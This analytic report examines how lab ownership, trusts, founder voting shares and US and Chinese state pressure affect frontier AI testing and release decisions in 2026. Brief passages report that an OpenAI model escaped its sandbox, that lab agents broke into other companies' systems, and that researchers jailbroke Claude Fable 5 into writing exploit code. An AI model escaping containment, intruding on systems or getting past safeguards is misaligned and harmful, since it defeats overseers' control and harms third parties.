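Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its power over the board gradually. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company said it expected them to focus on extreme risks, for example by making sure Anthropic's leaders had reasons to test for catastrophic dangers rather than just be first to market.

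The October 2026 prospectus divides control between the trust and the founders. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The other three are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and a director whose name the company had not yet disclosed, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters story. Shareholders elect those three, but a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders on these seats and on most other matters put to a shareholder vote.

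According to Anthropic's prospectus, this share was to be issued just before the stock sale closed. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the sale had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold to the public at $83 each.

The special share gives the founders voting control that does not depend on how much of the company they own. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $19.9 billion at the sale price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Together, the founders would own about 10 percent of the company, and 2 percent after their gifts, but would keep 50.1 percent of the votes. Each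 would still have about $4 billion that depends on the share price.

The founders vote their share by majority. If they can't reach one, their share follows the split in ordinary shareholders' votes, so outside investors could decide the matter. Seven founders voting yes or no can't tie, but six could divide three against three.

The trust has less direct power than its four seats suggest. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes it as able to block important decisions under undisclosed rules. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees advise the company and choose directors, and those directors supervise the executives who decide when to release a model. The trust also gets advance notice of some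 major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

It has been unclear for years who can overrule the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majorities would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fried sees such an override as a strength, because trustees who fear removal won't go too far. But it also limits how well the trust can protect the company from profit pressure, since the trustees would be most likely to back down when a cautious decision was expensive.

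The prospectus shifts this concern from outside investors to insiders. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees hold special shares that let them vote on a limited set of matters, but many also own a lot of ordinary stock. An employee with $2 million of stock would lose $400,000 if delaying a release cut the price by 20 percent. OpenAI's employees forced its board to retreat in 2023, and Anthropic's structure gives employees a formal role.

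The founders' special share expires once their voting company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. A founder loses membership by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and the others can remove a founder for cause. Once the share expires, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story. Staggered terms slow a takeover because a buyer can replace only about a third of the board each year. The trust's share has no expiry date. If it passed to someone outside the trust, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

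Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but considers it a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The backgrounds of the four trustees named in October 2026 support this second view, as they were the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The first group of trustees, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher.

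The trust has also been slow to use its main power. As of early October 2026, it had not filled one of its four board seats, which had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The remaining board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. The trust's appointees had been a majority only from April 14, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, until Kreps left.

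### xAI and Google DeepMind

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's. It had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public had no notice of the change, and CNBC reported it only in August 2025. No court or regulator had to approve it, whereas OpenAI spent most of a year negotiating with two attorneys general over its restructuring. The shareholders of a benefit corporation own it and can give up the status, while a nonprofit's assets are committed to its charitable purpose.

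Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and for several years the lab's founders sought independence through a separate legal structure, arguing that a single corporation shouldn't control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind depended on Google for money and computing power, so it had little to bargain with. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

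### Does structure predict conduct?

The ownership test predicts that labs with weaker profit motives will test their models for longer and release them less readily. The table lists labs' structures alongside some of their decisions. The examples are selective because nobody has a complete record of what each lab decided not to do.

| Lab and structure at the time | More cautious decisions | Riskier decisions |
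|---|---|---|
| OpenAI as a nonprofit, to March 2019 | Held back the full version of GPT-2 | – |
| OpenAI as a capped-profit company under nonprofit control, to October 2025 | Tested GPT-4 for six months | Tested GPT-4o for about a week; closed Superalignment |
| OpenAI as a public benefit corporation under the Foundation | Paused some training in August 2026 | Used a model widely before outside tests ended |
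| Anthropic as a public benefit corporation with a trust | Restricted Mythos; refused the Pentagon's terms | Weakened its pause pledge |
| Google DeepMind as part of a listed company | Google kept its LaMDA chatbot from general release before ChatGPT | Published Gemini 2.5's model card three weeks late |
| Meta as a listed company under its founder's control | Gave outside testers a version with few or no refusals | Resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety |
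| xAI as a benefit corporation, to May 2024 | Published a short card for Grok-1 | – |
| xAI without that status | Published Grok 4's card, six weeks late | Launched Grok-2 and Grok 3 without cards |

Google's handling of LaMDA is the clearest case of a company's legal structure not matching its caution. In 2022 Google, an ordinary listed company, was reluctant to release a chatbot widely because a bad answer could hurt its reputation. OpenAI, which had capped profits and a nonprofit board, launched ChatGPT that November. Google had a very profitable search business to protect, while OpenAI had little to lose. Profit pressure depends on how much a company already earns as well as on who controls it.

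The Future of Life Institute's grades are also only loosely related to company structure. For governance and accountability, Anthropic gets a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+, and xAI and Mistral an F. This is roughly the order one would expect, but partly because company structure is one of the indicators in that domain. Risk assessment is a better comparison because it measures testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all get a C+ in that domain, although DeepMind has no trust, nonprofit parent or public benefit status. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which also have conventional structures, range from D+ to F. Risk assessment grades therefore differ more among the conventionally structured labs than between DeepMind and Anthropic.

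The best evidence that corporate structure matters is OpenAI's restructuring. Its nonprofit status allowed two attorneys general to preserve the Foundation's control and add a safety veto, and investors had to accept both. According to the filing Reuters saw, Anthropic chose not to build image and video models so it could use its computing power for research and safety. An ordinary board might have demanded those products. But focusing on business customers who want a coding assistant is also sound commercial strategy, so the choice doesn't prove that Anthropic gave up profit.

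It is also hard to credit the trust with Anthropic's best-known acts of restraint, because they came before its appointees became a majority of sitting directors. The company refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and announced the Mythos restriction on April 7. It also weakened its pause pledge before the trust's appointees held a majority, so that majority wasn't responsible for the change. The trust may have influenced all three decisions through advice or the directors it had already appointed, but the founders' own views are a simpler explanation.

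Voting rules also can't remove a lab's need for money. Even if all $93.5 billion from Anthropic's public share sale had gone to the company, that sum and its existing cash would cover only 28 percent of its roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. The rest must come from customers, lenders or investors. Shareholders who can't win a vote can still make caution expensive by selling, because a lower share price forces the company to issue more stock to raise the same amount. To raise another $100 billion at $83 a share, Anthropic would have to issue new stock equal to about 7 percent of its existing shares. At half that price, it would have to issue about 14 percent.

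Insulating founders from investors doesn't necessarily make a company safer either. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, and for years the company pushed back against activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. Some investors wanted more caution than the founder did. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to Ya Libnan. Anthropic's special share would likewise protect its founders from shareholders who thought they were moving too fast.

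Cautious founders may also choose cautious governance structures, which would make those structures look effective even if they did nothing. Suppose that trusts have no effect, and that half of all founders are cautious and delay 60 percent of their risky releases, while the rest delay 20 percent. If three quarters of the cautious founders and a quarter of the others set up a trust, labs with trusts would delay 50 percent of risky releases on average, and labs without them 30 percent.

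Anthropic fits this pattern closely. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020, partly over safety, and then designed the trust themselves. But some cautious founders have decided against such arrangements. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, appointed guardians who could override investors when they started their own companies.

Comparing a lab before and after it changes structure reduces this problem, since many of the people stay the same. xAI published a model card with the only flagship model it released as a benefit corporation and none with the next two, which is consistent with the status having mattered. But no law required those cards, and one release is too few to show that publishing them had been xAI's practice.

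By contrast, OpenAI made its most criticised cuts in testing, in 2024 and early 2025, while the nonprofit controlled a company with capped profits. Its training pauses in 2026 came after the cap was removed. Removing the cap probably didn't cause this caution, because by then OpenAI's models were more dangerous, its agents had broken into another company, and the attorneys general had imposed their conditions.

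These structures also do little to limit state competition. They restrict investors, but not founders who want their country to lead or governments that can order a lab to release or withhold a model. A nonprofit board could rush a release for national reasons as readily as a company's board.

A better test of the guardians' power would be an open disagreement over a particular release between the executives and either the trust's directors or the Foundation's committee. The 2023 dispute at OpenAI comes closest, although it concerned Altman's honesty more than any one product. The guardians had the legal authority to act, but they still had to give way within five days.

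## US government pressure on labs to deploy and to hold back

Trustees and special shares can protect a lab from its investors, but not from its government. In 2026 the US government penalised Anthropic for keeping limits on Claude, forced the company's newest model offline for 19 days, and asked OpenAI to restrict a launch. During the same period, it was trying to override state AI safety laws.

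Such measures could have three motives, each of which should lead to different behavior. A government concerned mainly with national rivalry would help its own labs move quickly and keep their best models away from foreign states. One concerned mainly with misuse would treat equally dangerous models alike, whoever makes them. If domestic politics is the main motive, a company's treatment would depend on how well it gets on with the administration.

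### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Defense Department on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded terms that allowed any lawful use. Officials argued that the military, not its suppliers, should decide which lawful operations a product supports.

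Dario Amodei refused on February 26. He said officials had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to force it to remove the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Amodei called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

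The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation, which keeps Claude out of defense contracts, including other contractors' work for the department. Congress created the power to make such designations mainly to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. Altman said the deal kept OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. But the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law to define the limits. Amodei had argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Within days OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance, and Altman admitted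 that the company had rushed the deal.

Courts have split on the designations, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, more than eight months after Hegseth's announcement.

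National rivalry can explain the demand, since a military preparing for a possible war with China has a reason to want tools that the supplier doesn't restrict. It explains the punishment less well, because the department could have ended the contract and bought from OpenAI instead. The security argument has a similar weakness, because it would also apply to OpenAI, which controls and updates the models it supplies.

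The government also didn't consistently treat Anthropic as a threat. In June it let Anthropic give its strongest model to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The designation therefore looks more like a penalty for refusing than a precaution, although the appeals court's majority took the security argument seriously.

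Anthropic kept its limits, so the pressure did not make its deployment riskier. The pressure may have influenced other suppliers, who saw what could happen if they refused. But OpenAI was also winning a customer that its main rival had just lost, so it had an obvious commercial motive to hurry too.

### Removing federal rules and challenging state ones

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 AI order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. In a June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" and said it wanted America to lead the world in AI without unnecessary regulation.

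The revocation probably had little direct effect on testing. Biden's order had never required labs to get permission for a release or to test for a set length of time, and OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024, while the order was in force. Some joint testing with the government also began before the revocation and continued after it. In June 2026 Anthropic cited nearly two years of work with US agencies on testing before deployment.

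The administration then targeted state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The White House's stated reason was that differing state laws create inconsistent and costly rules for companies.

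An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's safety rules for frontier developers took effect a few weeks later. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a company that can raise $110 billion. Such a rule seems unlikely to give China the lead. General opposition to regulation explains the campaign better than rivalry with China does, though dozens of conflicting state laws could burden developers, especially smaller ones.

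### The June 2 order on testing before release

By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could find and exploit software flaws, which gave the administration a reason to reconsider its hands-off approach. In late May the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an order on the subject, then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials had been fighting for weeks over how strict and how compulsory testing should be.

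Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The most important change was a shorter testing period. The May draft had given the government up to 90 days to test a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final order allows up to 30 days.

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process with three parts:

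1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can secure important systems early.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to selected partners, not before the public launch. A lab that gives the government 30 days and then gives partners two weeks would launch publicly 44 days after handing the model over. Both periods are longer than most of the outside tests described earlier, which lasted between eight days and four weeks, although 30 days of access doesn't guarantee 30 days of testing.

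Whether a review takes 90 days or 30 matters more for competition between American companies than for competition with China. A 90-day review would use up all of a three-month lead over an American lab that skipped the review, but only a quarter to a half of the 6-to-12-month lead over China that Amodei estimates. A 30-day review would use up a third of the lead over the other lab and about 8 to 16 percent of the lead over China. If every American lab went through the same review, none would lose ground to the others.

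The order explicitly gives no authority to require licensing or approval of new models. It also covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or because it resisted its developers' control.

Fear of cyberattacks best explains the order, because the testing threshold depends on what a model can do and applies to every company. Rivalry also shaped the order's aims, which include "global AI dominance" and deploying the best technology rapidly. Parts of the order speed up deployment by requiring agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Politics within the administration delayed the signing and probably helped make the process voluntary.

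### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, while only a small number of partners could use Mythos, for defensive security work.

On June 12, Anthropic received a US export control directive to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern.

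The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak and said nobody had found a universal one. Anthropic argued that no lab could launch anything if the government recalled every model with such a flaw.

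Anthropic later tried the same tasks on weaker models and described the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

If those results are right, the suspension did not keep any ability shown in the report away from China. But the results come from the company that wanted the controls lifted. On June 12 officials may have known little more than that someone had bypassed the safeguards of a model with exceptional hacking skills, three days after its release. A short suspension to find out how widely the method worked is easy to defend.

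The directive's use of export controls is harder to defend as protection against misuse, because American criminals can use a jailbreak too. Officials may have chosen export controls because they already had those powers. The June 2 order gave them no way to stop a release, but it did not change agencies' existing legal powers, so the directive did not formally contradict it.

The government seems to have been responding to Anthropic's behavior as well as to its model's capabilities. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

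The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

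Second, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists these conditions, which appear in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. The conditions go well beyond fixing one jailbreak, which suggests that the government also used the suspension to gain more influence over later releases.

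Anthropic had commercial reasons to agree. It had recently filed for its share sale, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off at any time. In this case, profit pressure encouraged a lab to accept more testing. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and significant computing power for their research.

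The suspension may have increased rivalry abroad. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed why the European Union needs its own AI.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

In June, the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit its next model to partners the government had approved. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The day before the news broke, Lutnick spoke to Altman to make sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

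OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, while OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But the order against Fable had come two weeks earlier, so any lab would have known that refusing might lead to a similar order.

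OpenAI followed the process but objected to it, saying that such access controls should not become the norm because they keep the best tools from customers and network defenders. It also said that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and had not reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own framework.

The administration then approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026), and OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with officials and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". He did not say what the changes were, but if they improved the safeguards, the delay made the release somewhat safer.

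| Restriction | Legal form | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Compulsory export controls | June 12, 2026 | Controls lifted June 30; access restored July 1 | 18 days of controls, 19 without access |
| Mythos 5 | Same directive | June 12, 2026 | June 26 for some US organisations; controls lifted June 30 | 14 days for the first group; longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 | Government request | June 26, 2026 | July 9 | 13 days of limited access |
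| Claude in defense contracts | Supply-chain-risk designation | Announced February 27, 2026 | Still in force in mid-November | More than eight months |

Comparing Anthropic's Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best available way to separate security motives from political ones. The two companies had very different relations with the administration, but their models had similar abilities and both faced limits within two weeks, which fits a concern about misuse. Only Anthropic received a compulsory order, which fits a political motive. But Fable was already on sale, while OpenAI could still change its plans, and a government needs a stronger tool to recall a product than to delay one. The two cases also differ less than they appear to, because both companies had previewed their models to officials before launch.

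Rivalry with China is a weak explanation for why the government slowed GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the administration wanted adequate safeguards on models this powerful. Part of the concern was that Chinese or Russian spies would misuse a model, so rivalry did matter, but as a reason for caution. The thirteen-day delay was small relative to the national lead, at 4 to 7 percent of Amodei's estimate.

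OpenAI itself slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so the government didn't cause every delay that year. To the public, a delay that a lab chooses can look much like one that officials request, which makes it harder to tell whether the government caused any particular delay.

### The unpublished testing framework

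On August 4, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House and presented the framework the June order called for. The companies agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from press accounts, which Nolan (2026) collects in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

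The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers would submit nearly launch-ready models instead of early checkpoints, so government testers would see something close to the real product. That would address the old complaint about OpenAI's tests. But a serious fault found that late is expensive to fix, and the lab has customers waiting.

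During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the lab's own employees would have limited access. These restrictions are among the few government measures that address internal use. They would stop a lab from freely using a model to build the next one while its public release is pending. But they would not cover the months before submission, and OpenAI's long-horizon model escaped its sandbox during an internal trial, long before it was ready to launch.

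The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Nolan notes that Washington is most worried about open-weight releases from Chinese labs such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American process could hardly bind those labs, but it could cover American open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. If preventing misuse were the only aim, these models would be an obvious place to start. The exemption could be meant to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, but no official has explained it publicly. Some makers of open models fear that the exemption will hurt them, because customers may prefer "government-approved" closed models.

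Groups that seldom agree have criticised the framework's secrecy. On September 9 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish it. They accepted that parts might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could let those companies shape the market. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

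Keeping test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could otherwise train a model to answer them. That reason doesn't apply to the definitions of covered models, the length of the review or the rules for choosing partners. While those stay private, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally, so they can't rule out politics as a reason for any future delay.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

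OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. The accord refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership.

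Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop their models. In his model, each lab would still gain as much from speeding up, so the race would continue at the same pace. But audits could reduce the risk by getting labs to do more safety work.

This conclusion holds only if the audits don't affect launch dates. A lab that had to pass an outside audit before every release would lose time whether or not the rule mentioned speed. But under the accord, a lab that fails an audit can launch anyway without penalty. Public embarrassment might restrain it, particularly if the auditors publish their findings, but Gan's model leaves out this pressure.

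The signatories' releases did not obviously slow after the signing, though the record is too short to prove much. They launched four flagship models in the 67 days up to and including the day of the signing, and three in the 67 days after. They had probably scheduled some of the later launches before they signed.

Domestic politics best explains the timing. The accord followed a summer when agents from several labs broke into other companies' systems, and it let the administration show it was responding without passing a law. Rivalry may explain why the accord includes no speed limit. Basu writes that Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and a limit that bound only American companies would conflict with that aim. The companies had their own reasons to prefer self-regulation, so the lack of a limit doesn't show whether the government or the companies objected to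 one.

### The incident hotline with China

The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, alongside the dialogue they opened in September 2026. Governments have long used such lines to avoid misunderstandings. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

AI agents create a similar problem. Suppose agents from an American lab escaped a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and might reasonably suspect the US government. The US government could call them within hours to say that the agents were out of control and explain how to block them. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe this, since a government that had ordered an attack could say the same thing.

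The hotline can work only as fast as labs report incidents to their own governments. A lab that fears lawsuits or bad publicity has a reason to wait, so strict domestic reporting rules would make the hotline more useful. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity, one of Lutnick's conditions for lifting the Fable controls, could help.

National rivalry explains the hotline better than domestic politics or fear of criminal misuse does, because the hotline is mainly meant to stop an accident from becoming a conflict between states. It doesn't require either country to test an AI system for longer or delay a release. It also doesn't reliably show either side what the other's systems can do, so it can't correct the mistaken estimates that lead states to take unnecessary risks in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

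## Chinese labs and other labs with state backing

American officials influence frontier labs through contracts, orders and requests. The Chinese state also owns shares in several labs, and the government of Abu Dhabi owns one outright. If state competition were the main cause of risky deployment, labs with more state backing should test less and release sooner than labs that answer mostly to private investors.

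### Who owns the Chinese labs

DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded it with profits from his hedge fund. When its first funding round closed, Liang was the largest backer, contributing about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2026) had reported in May that a government chip fund was leading the round.

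A national AI fund contributed 1 billion yuan to DeepSeek's funding round, 2 percent of the total, and got better terms than the other outside investors. According to The Decoder, the others had to invest through a partnership that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. At DeepSeek's valuation of about 400 billion yuan, the fund's stake is about 0.25 percent. That is too small to decide a vote, but Liang has reasons to listen to a shareholder that belongs to his own government.

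State investors took a much larger part in the second round, which had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) by late October. 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), relaying figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, reports that state investors supplied 27 percent of the money. They included the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life. If the new shares sold at June's price, state investors would now own about 6 percent of DeepSeek, or less if the price was higher.

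DeepSeek's customers put little pressure on it. Its revenue had reached only $70 million by July 2026, according to The Information, and Liang told investors that he puts research on artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term profit. Until June 2026, DeepSeek was probably the closest thing in the industry to a frontier lab with a weak profit motive.

Z.ai has taken state money from several cities. Investors owned by the city of Shanghai put in 1 billion yuan in July 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025), and DIGITIMES lists funds from Beijing and Hangzhou among its earlier backers. But the founders and their allies controlled about a third of the shares before the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. RTHK (2026) reported that by June the share price had risen more than tenfold and Z.ai was planning a second listing in mainland China. The price later fell sharply, partly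 because early investors became free to sell. Z.ai spent about seven times its revenue on research and development in 2024, so it needs investors who will wait for profits.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, relies mainly on private technology companies. The venture arm of Meituan, a food delivery company, led a funding round in May 2026, and Alibaba and Tencent already held shares, according to China Daily. Yicai Global (2026) reported that China Mobile and a Beijing government fund joined as investors that month. Moonshot has more customers than DeepSeek, and its annualised revenue was $300 million in June (*The Next Web's Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*). It reportedly rents about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of its competitors (The Standard's *Moonshot AI plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August IFR reports*).

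Moonshot's preparations for a stock listing show how the state can shape a company without owning much of it. Foreign investors held their shares through an offshore company that controlled the Chinese business by contract. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* reports that Moonshot decided to dismantle this arrangement after Beijing made clear it was unlikely to grant an exemption. By November, Moonshot was moving investors' stakes to its main Chinese company, according to Sacra's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

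The Chinese state has more power over labs than its shareholdings suggest. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is a listed company with shareholders around the world and no large state owner. But in November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of its financial affiliate, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Staff at private labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent*.

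Competition for users in China is also intense. During the Lunar New Year holiday in 2026, Alibaba gave each Qwen user a 25-yuan shopping voucher, and Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan in cash gifts through its chatbot, The Information reported. This spending suggests that the state does not decide which company wins.

### State-funded developers elsewhere

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi is a clearer case of a state-backed lab. It belongs to a government research council and has no outside shareholders to satisfy. It makes the Falcon models, most of which anyone can download. Its technical reports focus on performance and efficiency and include little about dangerous abilities. But its models are well behind the frontier, so it has had less reason to test for those abilities.

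Switzerland's public universities released the model Apertus in September 2025 and published its weights, training methods and details of its training data. That is more than any of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index discloses about its best model. Apertus is far from the frontier, but it shows that public money can lead to more disclosure when the developer's purpose is research rather than national leadership.

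Mistral is a private company with government support. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11 percent of it in September 2025, and France's public investment bank is a smaller shareholder. The French armed forces use its models. To avoid costs, Mistral lobbied in 2023 against strict European rules for general-purpose models. The French government backed its position, partly because it wanted a European company that could compete with the American ones.

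### China's rules before a public release

Chinese companies face a compulsory check that American companies have never had. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must assess and register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public, if the service could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, wrote the rules with six other agencies and leads their enforcement. A technical standard sets out the tests. For a new model, the process has four main steps:

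1. The company checks its training data. If more than 5 percent of the material from one source is illegal or harmful, it can't use that source.
2. It tests the model's answers. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and must put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones.
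3. It submits the results, its question bank and its list of blocked keywords to the regulator's provincial office, which runs its own tests and passes the file to the national office.
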